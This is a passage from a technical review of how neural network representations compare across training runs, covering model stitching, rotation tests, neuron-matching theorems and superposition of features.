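They applied this to the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. A random rotation of the layer reduced the number of concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, reports a significant drop in both networks tested. It also finds that for most concepts the best single neuron was a better detector than the best direction after rotation. Those directions were random, though, so this doesn't show that a carefully chosen weighted sum would be worse than a neuron.

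Bau and colleagues' count is much stronger evidence than Szegedy and colleagues' examples, and it contradicts their claim that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. It doesn't contradict the algebra above, because the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. Bau and colleagues note this and conclude that a layer's interpretability is a different property from how well it separates the categories.

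The rotation test also covers only one network at a time. Every run could have neurons that match nameable concepts, even if the concepts differ from run to run. Kapoor and colleagues' rotation test is more relevant to whether separate runs share neurons. In that test, the original neurons of convolutional networks matched across runs better than random mixtures did.

### Joining two networks

The second approach is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used it to compare training runs. They cut two trained networks, A and B, after layer $\ell$, and joined the lower part of B to the upper part of A through a simple extra layer $s$:

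$$A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le \ell}.$$

They froze both parts and trained only $s$ on the original task. In a convolutional network, $s$ takes weighted sums of the channels, with the same weights at every position. The stitching penalty is the difference in test error between the combined network and A.

The extra layer has the same role as $M$ in the algebra, but it only has to reproduce what the upper part of A uses. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 neurons with random outputs to a layer. This lowers CKA, even though the layer has lost no information. A stitch can ignore the new neurons by giving them zero weight.

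They trained two networks from different seeds for each of several designs on CIFAR-10, including narrow, wide and very deep ResNets and a vision transformer. Stitching worked at every layer, with a penalty of at most about 3%. CKA varied widely across pairs of seeds and could sometimes be 0. Stitching also worked when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images. On ImageNet, the lower layers of networks trained without labels could replace those of a network trained with labels, with a penalty of at most 5%.

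Bansal and colleagues conjectured that nearly all networks produced by the same training procedure can be stitched together in this way. As a control, they stitched in the lower part of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. The extra layer therefore can't solve the task by itself.

These results can be consistent with SVCCA's finding that the middle layers differ between seeds, because two middle layers could share the directions that matter for the task and differ in many others. SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction that survives the 99% cut, while stitching ignores any direction that the upper part doesn't use.

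### What a successful stitch shows

Later work found that stitching can succeed between layers that have little in common. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that a late layer of one network could often replace a much earlier layer with little loss of accuracy. This was unexpected because researchers usually assume that each layer discards some detail and so should resemble only its neighbours.

Balogh and Jelasity turned this into a test in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth, and whether the most similar layer in its own network was itself.

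They compared two ways of fitting the stitch. The first trained it on the task, as Bansal and colleagues did. The second, direct matching, used least squares, without labels, to make the stitch's output as close as possible to the activity that the upper part normally receives. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer. The last row is the rate for guessing at random among ResNet-18's eight residual blocks or ViT-Ti's twelve transformer blocks.

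| How the stitch was fitted and scored | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, two seeds | ViT-Ti, two seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the task, scored by accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

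When similarity was measured with a stitch trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to a different layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity argue that such a stitch tends to produce activity that is unlike anything the upper part of the network normally receives but happens to lead to the right answers. Direct matching did much better on ResNets. None of the methods did well across seeds on transformers, perhaps partly because the test counts a match with a neighbouring block as a mistake, even though each block only adds to the output of the one before.

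Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that relied on different information. They trained one network to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to recognise the background colour and ignore the digit. They then trained the stitch on images in which each digit always had the same colour. At every layer they tried, joining the colour network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers gave higher accuracy than the digit network alone.

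In a stricter version, Smith and colleagues used plain patches of colour without digits, and stitched the lower part of a colour network into a network trained on grey digits. The combined network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy. They also replaced the lower network with random vectors, grouped into one noisy cluster per category, and fed these to the stitch. With a network trained on ImageNet as the upper part, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest stitching points, 96.59% at the third and 100% after that. The ImageNet network's accuracy on real images was 76.13%.

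They suggest that stitching succeeds largely because the activity forms well-separated clusters, and they found that accuracy fell as they made the clusters noisier. Algebra supports this explanation. Suppose a fully connected layer's activity forms ten tight clusters, one per category, whose centres $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$ are linearly independent. Then for any ten target points $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$, some matrix $M$ satisfies $Mc_k = t_k$ for every $k$. A linear stitch can therefore send each cluster to any point the upper part of the network requires, regardless of what the clusters represent. It can even scramble the categories. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to label each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on, which worked well in the later layers.

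Bansal and colleagues' control doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained network doesn't sort images into clusters by category. A low penalty in the later layers may mean only that both networks have sorted the images into the same categories, which we already knew from their accuracy. The images are not yet sorted in the earliest layers, but the control also had a smaller penalty there.

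This doesn't refute the linear-readout argument, which requires the second network to reproduce the first one's activity, not just its answers. But it removes much of the support that stitching seemed to provide. The colour experiment also shows why the choice of inputs matters. When every digit has its own colour, a layer that represents colour and a layer that represents digits can have similar spans, and the difference appears only on images where digits appear in other colours.

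### Linear maps between seeds since 2025

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, designed a test for such differences and applied it to pairs of networks trained from different seeds. For each training image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the lower network's activity at the cut was almost the same as for the real image. They then fitted the stitch on these artificial images, using the other network's own response to them as the target.

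If the other network responds the same way to an artificial image as to the real one, a stitch fitted on these images also works on real ones. If it responds differently, no stitch can work on both images, because the stitch receives the same activity for each and can't turn that activity into two different responses.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched the lower layers of four kinds of network into the same ResNet-18: the ResNet-18 itself, one trained from a second seed, one that had learned most of its layers without labels, and one that relied on coloured pixels added to reveal the category. With ordinary stitching, all four scored highly in the deep layers, even when the stitch was fitted by least squares. With the artificial images, similarity fell more sharply for the second seed than for the network itself, and more sharply still for the network trained mostly without labels. It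 soon fell to chance for the network that relied on coloured pixels.

Two networks trained from different random seeds thus have more in common than two networks that use different cues, but they are not interchangeable. How much networks share also depends on their training. Networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, were more similar to each other than ordinary networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check these scores against, and that their study covers only image classifiers.

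Other recent work uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. They are a useful test because reconstruction requires more information than the input's category. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), autoencoders trained from five seeds could not reconstruct inputs directly from each other's lists. A version that described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs had 5 to 35 times lower reconstruction error when the compressing and reconstructing halves came from different seeds. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) fits a linear map between ordinary autoencoders from two seeds, starting from only five reference inputs. The halves joined by this map could reconstruct images without further training.

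These results favour the subspace view because the coordinates differ between runs while the relations among inputs are largely the same. But they concern the short list of numbers in the middle of an autoencoder, and may not hold for every layer of a large network.

Most of the evidence for language models comes from comparing models of different sizes or from different developers. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that linear stitches could connect such models, but the weaker model consistently limited the combination's performance. Linear maps can therefore carry useful information between models, but we can infer little from this about how much two seeds of the same model share.

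### What the view implies for explanations

If separately trained networks share only subspaces, then what a particular neuron detects depends on the training run. "Neuron 214 detects snouts" would be a fact about one network. An explanation meant to hold for other runs would have to name a direction or a subspace and identify it by its activity on a set of inputs. A weighted sum such as "0.6 of neuron 3 plus 0.8 of neuron 90" would not identify it across runs, because it depends on the run just as much as a single neuron does.

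A span has no preferred directions, which makes it hard to name individual ones. If two runs had exactly the same span, every direction in one would be perfectly correlated with a direction in the other. All the CCA correlations would then be 1, and CCA could return any set of uncorrelated directions. A researcher who wants to explain single directions needs another criterion for choosing them, such as their variance, their effect on the output, or their match with a labelled concept. Otherwise the explanation has to be about the subspace as a whole.

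A direction's effect may also depend on its strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* notes that scaling up a layer's activity can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so an explanation of what a direction does may have to give the range of strengths over which it holds.

The view also doesn't explain the 80% drop that Bau and colleagues found. The rotation didn't change the span, so something else made the original axes easier to label. An obvious candidate is the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately.

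## The case for comparing neurons

The main reason to think that a neuron's own axis is special is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating a layer's weighted sums and then applying ReLU generally gives a different result from applying ReLU first and then rotating.

### What a ReLU does to a rotation

Networks A and B, the two-neuron example above, show the effect exactly. Before the ReLU, their neurons span the same subspace, because B's sums are $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. After the ReLU, A's first output is $\max(0, x_1)$, which is flat where $x_1$ is negative and rises where $x_1$ is positive, so its graph has a crease along the line $x_1=0$. A's second output has a crease along $x_2=0$. B's outputs have creases along the diagonals $x_1=-x_2$ and $x_1=x_2$.

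A weighted sum of A's outputs can have creases only along A's two lines, and a weighted sum of B's outputs only along the diagonals. The spans were identical before the ReLU, but after it they therefore share only the zero function (and constants, if we allow those). They still overlap a good deal in an approximate sense, as the regression of A's neurons on B's showed.

This is consistent with the algebraic argument for subspaces, that the next layer can undo any rotation of a layer's outputs. The next layer could use rotated outputs just as well, but a ReLU layer can't normally produce them. Khosla and Williams make this point against the usual justification for measures unaffected by rotation, which leaves out the fact that the nonlinear function acts along the neurons' own axes.

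*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that the choice of nonlinear function directly causes a network's activity to line up with particular axes. These axes are not always the neurons' own, so a nonlinear function can favour some directions without favouring individual neurons.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether later layers can make up for a rotation before the ReLU. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, multiplied the first layer's preactivations by a random rotation, froze that layer, and retrained the layers after it. They then repeated these steps layer by layer through the network.

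Retraining could undo the rotation completely if the network had no nonlinear functions, but in the real network accuracy still dropped significantly, and more so at later layers. The extra error was about as large as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating a single layer and leaving the others free to retrain also raised the error significantly.

A rotated layer's preactivations have the same span as before, so this is good evidence that the span before the ReLU isn't what makes a trained layer useful. But the evidence comes from one small network and one dataset and, like the Network Dissection rotation test, concerns one network at a time.

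### Soft matching and the rotation test

Khosla and Williams devised soft matching to compare axes across runs with a score that changes under rotation and works for layers of unequal width. If the layers have $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons, soft matching gives each neuron in the first layer a weight of $1/N_x$ and divides that weight among neurons in the second layer, so that each of those gets a total of exactly $1/N_y$. When the layers are equally wide, the best score can be reached without splitting any neuron's weight, so it is the same as the score for one-to-one matching.

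Unlike semi-matching, soft matching limits how much weight each neuron can receive. Take two layers X and Y with three neurons each and nothing in common, and a third layer Z that has copies of all six. Semi-matching gives both X and Y a perfect score with Z, although X and Y score 0 with each other. A very wide layer can thus look similar to any other layer. Under soft matching, each neuron of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can take only 1/6, so the score between X and Z is 0.5.

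Khosla and Williams used the score in a rotation test like the one Kapoor and colleagues later ran, but they rotated one network's activity gradually. They took a random rotation $Q$ and applied fractions of it, $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). If networks share axes, the score should fall steadily as $\alpha$ increases.

The score fell steadily for two ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, in both an early and a late convolutional layer. It also fell for a ResNet20 compared with a VGG16, and for a network trained on CIFAR-10 compared with one trained on CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams conclude that the axes match better than chance, though they are "obviously not identical".

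The effect is visible in AlexNet's first layer, where many filters are clean edge detectors. Few traces of edges remain after a random rotation of the filters.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. They found consistent axes between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report that these axes have advantages such as fewer active neurons and shorter wiring. The preprint came out in 2024, and the paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

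### Language models

The effect is much weaker in the part of language models that *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examines, the residual stream. This vector carries each token's information from block to block. As with the class token of vision transformers, no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one by one, so the ReLU argument gives no reason to expect shared axes there.

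De Varda and colleagues computed the average activity for each of 627 sentences in 12 language models. Using Pythia-160M as the reference, they matched every coordinate in one model to its most correlated coordinate in another, counting negative correlations as matches too, and scored the matches on held-out sentences. Across the 12 pairs, the mean correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and positive for every pair. The pair made up of Pythia-160M and a copy trained from another seed scored highest, at 0.30, but its drop after rotation was about the same as for the others.

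If two layers of 768 uncorrelated coordinates, the width of Pythia-160M, were exact copies, they would score 1, and randomly rotating one of them would lower the score to about 0.12. A drop of 0.02 is real but tiny next to that. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best matches, and it did far better than the original axes in every model. They call the axes "partially canonical" and add that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision and hearing networks.

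These shared axes come mostly from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training (not significant) and 0.014 at the end, across five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. De Varda and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that Adam, a common method for adjusting weights, scales each weight's update separately, so it treats the coordinates differently from mixtures of them. The other is that the blocks contain neurons that do have a nonlinear function, so a coordinate that gets most of its input from a few of those neurons may behave like them.

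### Axes that matter but differ between runs

Brown and colleagues also have evidence against comparing neurons. They trained pairs of ResNet20s from different seeds at several widths, up to 32 times the usual width, and measured the average correlation between neurons after the best one-to-one matching. The correlation stayed nearly constant as width grew.

Earlier work on averaging networks made this surprising. Reordering the neurons of one network to fit another and then averaging their weights usually produces a network worse than either. But for wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the increase in error falls below 2%. A natural explanation would be that wide networks are nearly the same apart from the order of their neurons. Brown and colleagues argue that this must be true at infinite width, because both networks then contain every possible starting neuron.

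Their measurements suggest instead that wide networks tolerate disturbance better than narrow ones. Averaging did less harm in wide networks even without reordering the neurons, and even when a trained network was averaged with a random one whose weights were equally large. Successful averaging therefore makes the neurons look more similar than they are.

Brown and colleagues then compared trained networks with untrained ones. In all but the narrowest networks, the matched correlation was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. They take this as evidence against shared neurons, which at first sight is hard to reconcile with the rotation tests.

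But the two tests use different baselines. A random rotation keeps the trained network's activity and changes only its axes. An untrained network has different and probably much simpler activity, in which a few strong patterns account for most of the variation. Every neuron is then a mixture of the same few patterns, so with enough neurons to choose from, a near-copy is easy to find. Training adds more patterns and makes near-copies rarer. The rotation test is therefore better evidence on whether axes are shared at all, while the low correlation between trained networks shows that most of their neurons match only loosely.

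Together with the retraining experiment, these results suggest that a network needs suitable axes, but that many sets of axes can give the same accuracy. Brown and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

The choice seems to depend partly on the early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing only two blocks significantly raised the matched correlation in both ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer. They generally averaged over all layers, so part of the increase may come from the frozen layers, which match perfectly. A ResNet20 with the nonlinear function removed from its residual stream gave similar results to an ordinary one, although they had suspected that the residual stream was responsible.

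### When equal spans force equal neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, two networks that share subspaces must also share neurons. The title refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task are more likely to be alike.

Write $z_\ell$ for the preactivations of layer $\ell$, which has $d_\ell$ neurons in network A. The next layer's preactivations are

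$$z_{\ell+1}=W_{\ell+1}\operatorname{ReLU}(z_\ell)+b_{\ell+1}.$$

Two networks A and B are *weakly equivalent* at layer $\ell$ if a single linear map plus a constant turns A's preactivations into B's on every input without losing information: $z^B_\ell = T_\ell z^A_\ell + a_\ell$. They are *strongly equivalent* if each of A's preactivations can be paired with a distinct preactivation in B that is a nonzero multiple of it.

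A neuron is *used* if its preactivation is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Its crease then lies among the inputs and affects the next layer's activity. Neurons with the same crease count as one. $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of used neurons in layer $\ell$ with which any network of the same general design can reduce its error on the task to $\varepsilon$.

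The theorem assumes that A and B are weakly equivalent at two adjacent layers, $\ell$ and $\ell+1$. It concludes that every used neuron of A in layer $\ell$ has its own exact counterpart in B. The proof for ReLU layers follows the creases:

1. There are two ways to get from A's preactivations at layer $\ell$ to B's at layer $\ell+1$. One can map across to B and then apply B's layer, or apply A's layer and then map across. Weak equivalence at both layers means that the two routes give the same result on every input.
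2. By the second route, the result has a crease wherever a used neuron of A crosses zero. The slope there jumps by an amount proportional to that neuron's outgoing weights. Mapping across can't remove the crease, because the map loses no information, and a linear map can't add new ones.
3. By the first route, the result has creases only where neurons of B cross zero.
4. Both routes give the same function, so the creases must coincide. Each used neuron of A therefore crosses zero on the same inputs as some neuron of B.
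5. Two linear functions that are zero on the same flat surface are multiples of each other. A's neuron and B's neuron thus have proportional preactivations.

In the example with two neurons, A and B are weakly equivalent before the ReLU, but their creases lie along different lines. If A's next layer uses both neurons, no next layer of B can be weakly equivalent to it.

A network that reduces its error to $\varepsilon$ must have at least $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ used neurons, and all of them have counterparts. This gives the bound

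$$\text{fraction of A's neurons with an exact counterpart}\ \ge\ \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}.$$

If a task requires at least 300 neurons, the bound guarantees that at least 75% of the neurons match exactly in a layer of 400, but only 7.5% in a layer of 4,000. The actual share can be higher, since the theorem applies to every neuron that A uses, not only the 300 that the task requires.

Yamins and Nayebi prove the same result for the softplus, $\log(1+e^t)$, a smooth version of the ReLU. The softplus has no crease, so the proof relies on where each neuron's curvature lies.

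### When the spans agree only approximately

Real networks are never exactly weakly equivalent. For that case Yamins and Nayebi count a neuron as matched if its score with its partner is at least $\theta$, where 1 means an exact match. Let $\omega_\ell$ and $\omega_{\ell+1}$ be the root-mean-square errors of the linear maps at the two layers. Then

$$\text{matched fraction}\ \ge\ \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}-\frac{\left(\lVert W^B_{\ell+1}\rVert\,\omega_\ell+\omega_{\ell+1}\right)^2}{\kappa(\theta)^2\,d_\ell}.$$

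Here $\lVert W^B_{\ell+1}\rVert$ is the largest factor by which B's next layer can stretch its input. If both errors shrink to zero while the networks stay within a fixed, bounded family, the matched fraction eventually reaches at least $m_\ell/d_\ell$.

Before then, the strength of the guarantee depends on the constant $\kappa(\theta)$. The proof shows that this constant is positive but gives no value, and Yamins and Nayebi leave the calculation for later work. Suppose again that 300 of 400 neurons are required, and that the expression in brackets equals 2. This is a small error. If all 400 preactivations have variance 1, it leaves 1% of their variance unexplained. With $\kappa=1$, the guarantee falls from 75% to 74%. With $\kappa=0.1$, it falls below zero, so the bound is uninformative.

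A second theorem assumes weak equivalence only at a final layer, rather than throughout the network. It also assumes that every layer is minimal, meaning roughly that each neuron makes its own distinguishable contribution. Strong equivalence then spreads backwards, layer by layer, for all weights outside an exceptional set of zero volume. Training doesn't sample weights uniformly, so it could in principle produce weights in the exceptional set. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this, but list it as an open problem.

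The approximate version of this second theorem weakens quickly with depth. Each step backwards can multiply the error by some factor $L$, and the loss in the guarantee grows with the square of the error. If $L$ is 3, five steps can multiply the loss by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

### How the theorem can hold when most neurons are unmatched

In AlexNet's conv4, 92% of the neurons had no match above 0.5, and in GPT-2 only a few per cent were universal. Both results are compatible with the theorem only if at least one of its premises fails badly.

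The premise most likely to fail is that the networks are linearly equivalent at two adjacent layers. Yamins and Nayebi themselves reproduce a measurement by Thobani and colleagues, who compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. A linear map aligned the networks quite well before each nonlinear function and much worse after it, and then the next layer's weights improved the alignment again. This pattern repeated from layer to layer.

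Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop as a sign that the neurons are used. It also suggests that many neurons lack close counterparts. If every neuron in one network were a positive multiple of a neuron in the other, the ReLU would preserve this relation and the fit would stay about as good.

Suppose each network's preactivations are independent and normally distributed, and a linear map from the first network's preactivations explains 90% of the variance in the second's. If the neurons match one-to-one, regression still explains about 86% of the variance after the ReLU. If the second network's axes are a random rotation of the first's and the layer is wide, regression explains only about 48%. A large drop after the ReLU therefore suggests that the axes are rotated.

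The same calculation shows that a partial linear fit does not imply shared neurons. If two wide layers are identical before the ReLU except for a random rotation, they share no neurons, yet regression still explains about 54% of the variance after the ReLU. The linear maps that Kapoor and colleagues fitted in deeper layers explained only about a quarter of the variance. This comparison is rough because real activity is neither normal nor independent, but fits of that quality are far from the exact equivalence the theorem requires.

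Even a very good fit may not be enough. Suppose both networks must give the next layer the squared distance of a point from the origin, $x_1^2+x_2^2$. Network A can approximate each square with a chain of straight segments, using one ReLU neuron per segment. With 20 segments for each coordinate between −3 and 3, it needs 40 neurons. Network B can do the same with the rotated coordinates $y_1$ and $y_2$, because $y_1^2+y_2^2$ equals $x_1^2+x_2^2$. For points within 3 of the origin, the two results differ by at most 0.045, on a scale from 0 to 9.

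The two networks are then exactly weakly equivalent at the first layer and very nearly so at the next, and almost all the neurons are used. Yet if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed, no neuron of A can correlate above 0.71 with any neuron of B. With ten times as many segments, the difference shrinks by a factor of 100, but the neurons match no better. So $\kappa$ can be very small in wide layers. This is consistent with the approximate theorem, which fixes the width of the layers before letting the errors shrink.

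The theorem also requires the inputs to fill a continuous region, since a crease can't be defined on a finite list of images. This requirement excludes the case Kornblith and colleagues warned about, in which layers fit each other perfectly only because they have more neurons than there are test images.

Unused neurons are a less promising explanation. A neuron counts as unused if it is always on or always off for the data, or if the next layer multiplies its output by exactly zero. Yamins and Nayebi show that a network can do without such neurons, since one can delete them or absorb their effect into the linear part of the layer. But training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so nearly every neuron that switches on and off counts as used, however slight its effect. Neurons with a very slight effect could still go unmatched in practice, because their creases hardly change the next layer's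 activity.

The theorem matches the creases of two networks but not the number of neurons that share each crease. One network may therefore have more duplicates of a neuron than the other, as with the six and five face neurons in the earlier example. But many neurons lack a good partner even under semi-matching, so duplicates can explain only part of the result.

The guarantee also depends on $m_\ell/d_\ell$, the ratio of the minimum width the task requires to the layer's actual width. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this ratio is often moderate or high in real networks, mainly because larger language models, trained with more data and computation, keep reaching lower error, so the added neurons must be useful. But a useful neuron may not be necessary for reaching that error. The minimum $m_\ell$ is taken over all networks that reach the same error, including ones that no training run would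 find, and nobody can determine it just by examining a trained network. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating it by narrowing a layer, or removing its neurons, until the network can no longer do the task.

In transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that neurons inside the blocks should have privileged axes, but that the coordinates of the residual stream need not. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' results for the class token. It doesn't explain the small effect de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream, as they point out. It also doesn't explain the GPT-2 results, because the neurons Gurnee and colleagues compared were inside the blocks.

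If spare width were the main reason neurons go unmatched, narrower networks should match better. Brown and colleagues' measurements don't show this clearly. The correlation between two trained networks hardly changed with width. Two trained networks matched better than two untrained ones only when the networks were narrowest, and this must be mainly because untrained networks matched less well when they were narrow.

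## The case for comparing features held in superposition

A layer with more neurons than its task requires can use them in many ways, which may explain why some neurons have no match in another network. A third view assumes instead that layers have too few neurons. If a network represents more features than a layer has neurons, the features have to overlap, and they may overlap differently in two training runs. The two networks would then differ in both their neurons and the subspaces those neurons span, even if they represented the same features.

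Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks can arrange five features as a pentagon in two neurons. Suppose two networks do this with five uncorrelated features that are equally common and equally important. Network A gives features 1 to 5 the directions 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Network B gives them 0°, 144°, 288°, 72° and 216°, which are the same directions in a different order. Because the features are interchangeable, both orders work equally well, and which one a network learns depends on chance.

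A's first neuron responds to the five features with strengths 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. B's first neuron responds with strengths 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81. The pairwise products of these strengths sum to zero, so the two neurons are uncorrelated. The same is true of every other pair, so CKA and linear regression also give a score of 0.

A later layer can still identify the features equally well in A and B. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the activity has a component of 1 along that feature's direction and at most 0.31 along any other feature's. A later neuron that takes the component along one feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 and applies a ReLU will therefore respond only to that feature.

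### How rare features can share neurons

The toy networks compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct the list. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ a constant and $I_i$ the feature's importance, the error when only feature $i$ is present, at strength 1, is

$$I_i\left(1-\operatorname{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2+b_i)\right)^2+\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\operatorname{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i+b_j)^2.$$

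The first term is small if the network represents feature $i$ well. The second is interference, the false signal that feature $i$ produces in the reconstruction of the others. Without the ReLU, every overlap between two directions would add to the error, and Elhage and colleagues explain that representing more features than dimensions would never be worthwhile. The ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps and, with a slightly negative $b_j$, from small positive ones.

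Interference adds up when several features are present together, so the features have to be rare. Superposition also works better in wide layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which studies the same kind of toy network, describes the overlaps that cause this interference as minimal when there are few features per neuron and substantial when there are many.

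A rough calculation shows how much the ReLU matters. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 1,000 features in random directions, and five features are present on each input, all at strength 1. The component of the activity along one feature's direction explains only about 9% of that feature's variance, because the feature is absent on nearly all inputs and the component is then just interference from other features. If a neuron subtracts 0.5 from this component and applies a ReLU, its output explains about 79%.

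This weakens the linear-readout argument for comparing spans. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums, and the sums available to it differ between layers with different spans. But the next layer then applies a ReLU, which can remove most of the interference. Two next layers could therefore compute much the same thing even if the layers feeding them have spans with little in common.

### When a decoder can recover the features

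Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that deals with reconstructing a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. This is impossible in general, but it can work if most of the numbers are zero. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply the standard result to neural networks. If at most $K$ of $n$ features are present at once, $m$ neurons are enough to recover them with high probability when

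$$m > C\,K\ln\frac{n}{K}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the setting, and nobody knows its exact value in general. With $C=1$, a layer of 100 neurons could hold 1,000 features, provided no more than about 28 were present at once.

Elhage and colleagues express the limit in terms of how often each feature occurs. If every feature is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, then $K$ is about $pn$, and the number of features per neuron is at most $1/(p\ln(1/p))$, again up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, the limit is about 4 features per neuron if each feature is present on 10% of inputs, and about 22 if each is present on 1%.

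Compressed sensing takes the directions of the features as known. In a trained network they aren't, so researchers estimate the directions and the features together, which is called sparse coding. Klindt and colleagues describe it as an alternation between two steps:

1. Keep the directions fixed, and find the few feature strengths that best reproduce the activity on each input.
2. Keep the strengths fixed, and adjust the directions to reduce the remaining error.

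Even a perfect result doesn't determine the order or scale of the features. This doesn't affect comparisons between two runs, because matching features by correlation doesn't depend on either.

The first step is slow and can get stuck in a poor solution. A sparse autoencoder replaces it with a much faster one, a single layer of weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function. However, Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such an encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery. They suggest this limitation could be why the latents do not always recur across models.

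The theory also assumes that the layer's activity is a weighted sum of feature directions. Klindt and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The network's activity on the combined picture was close to the sum of its activities on the other two. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activity but not in the raw pixels. This is encouraging, but ten examples are very few. Klindt and colleagues also cite a theorem on why training a classifier should produce linear representations, but they note that it assumes as many neurons as features, so it doesn't cover superposition.

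### The effect on neuron matching

Longon, Klindt and Khosla, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out what different arrangements do to a one-to-one matching score. Let $Z$ be a table of the true features, with one row per input and one column per feature. Two networks represent the same features, so their activation tables are

$$X = ZA, \qquad Y = ZB.$$

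The mixing matrices $A$ and $B$ have one row per feature and one column per neuron. Column $a_i$ lists how strongly neuron $i$ of the first network responds to each feature. Longon and colleagues assume that the features are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance, and they scale them so that $Z^\top Z = I$. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ have length 1, the correlation between two neurons is

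$$x_i^\top y_j = a_i^\top Z^\top Z\, b_j = a_i\cdot b_j.$$

The features have dropped out. The matching score is the best achievable average of $a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)}$ over all pairings $\pi$, so it depends only on the two mixing matrices. It reaches 1 only if the two networks have the same columns in some order. (Longon and colleagues also allow columns with reversed signs, but those would have a correlation of −1 under their definition.)

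In their first example, one network has a neuron that responds to a single feature, and the other has a neuron that responds equally to that feature and two others. The second neuron's column has three entries of $1/\sqrt3$, so the two neurons correlate at $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. If the second neuron mixes $k$ features equally, the correlation is $1/\sqrt k$. Networks A and B from the earlier example are the case $k=2$, and they have only two neurons each and no superposition, so mixing can lower the correlation without superposition.

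Longon and colleagues' second example uses an open-ended sequence of feature pairs, which I close into a ring here to make the sums exact. Suppose three neurons of one network respond to the feature pairs (1,2), (3,4) and (5,6), and three neurons of the other respond to (2,3), (4,5) and (6,1). Two neurons from different networks share at most one feature. When they share one, each gives it a weight of $1/\sqrt2$, so their correlation is 0.5, and no neuron has a better match than this. Regression explains only half of each neuron's variance, because each neuron correlates at 0.5 with two neurons of the other network and those two together explain half.

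Random mixing lowers the scores much further. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons in each network, the correlation between two randomly mixed neurons, one from each network, typically has a magnitude of around 0.03. A neuron's best match among the other network's 100 neurons reaches only about 0.08.

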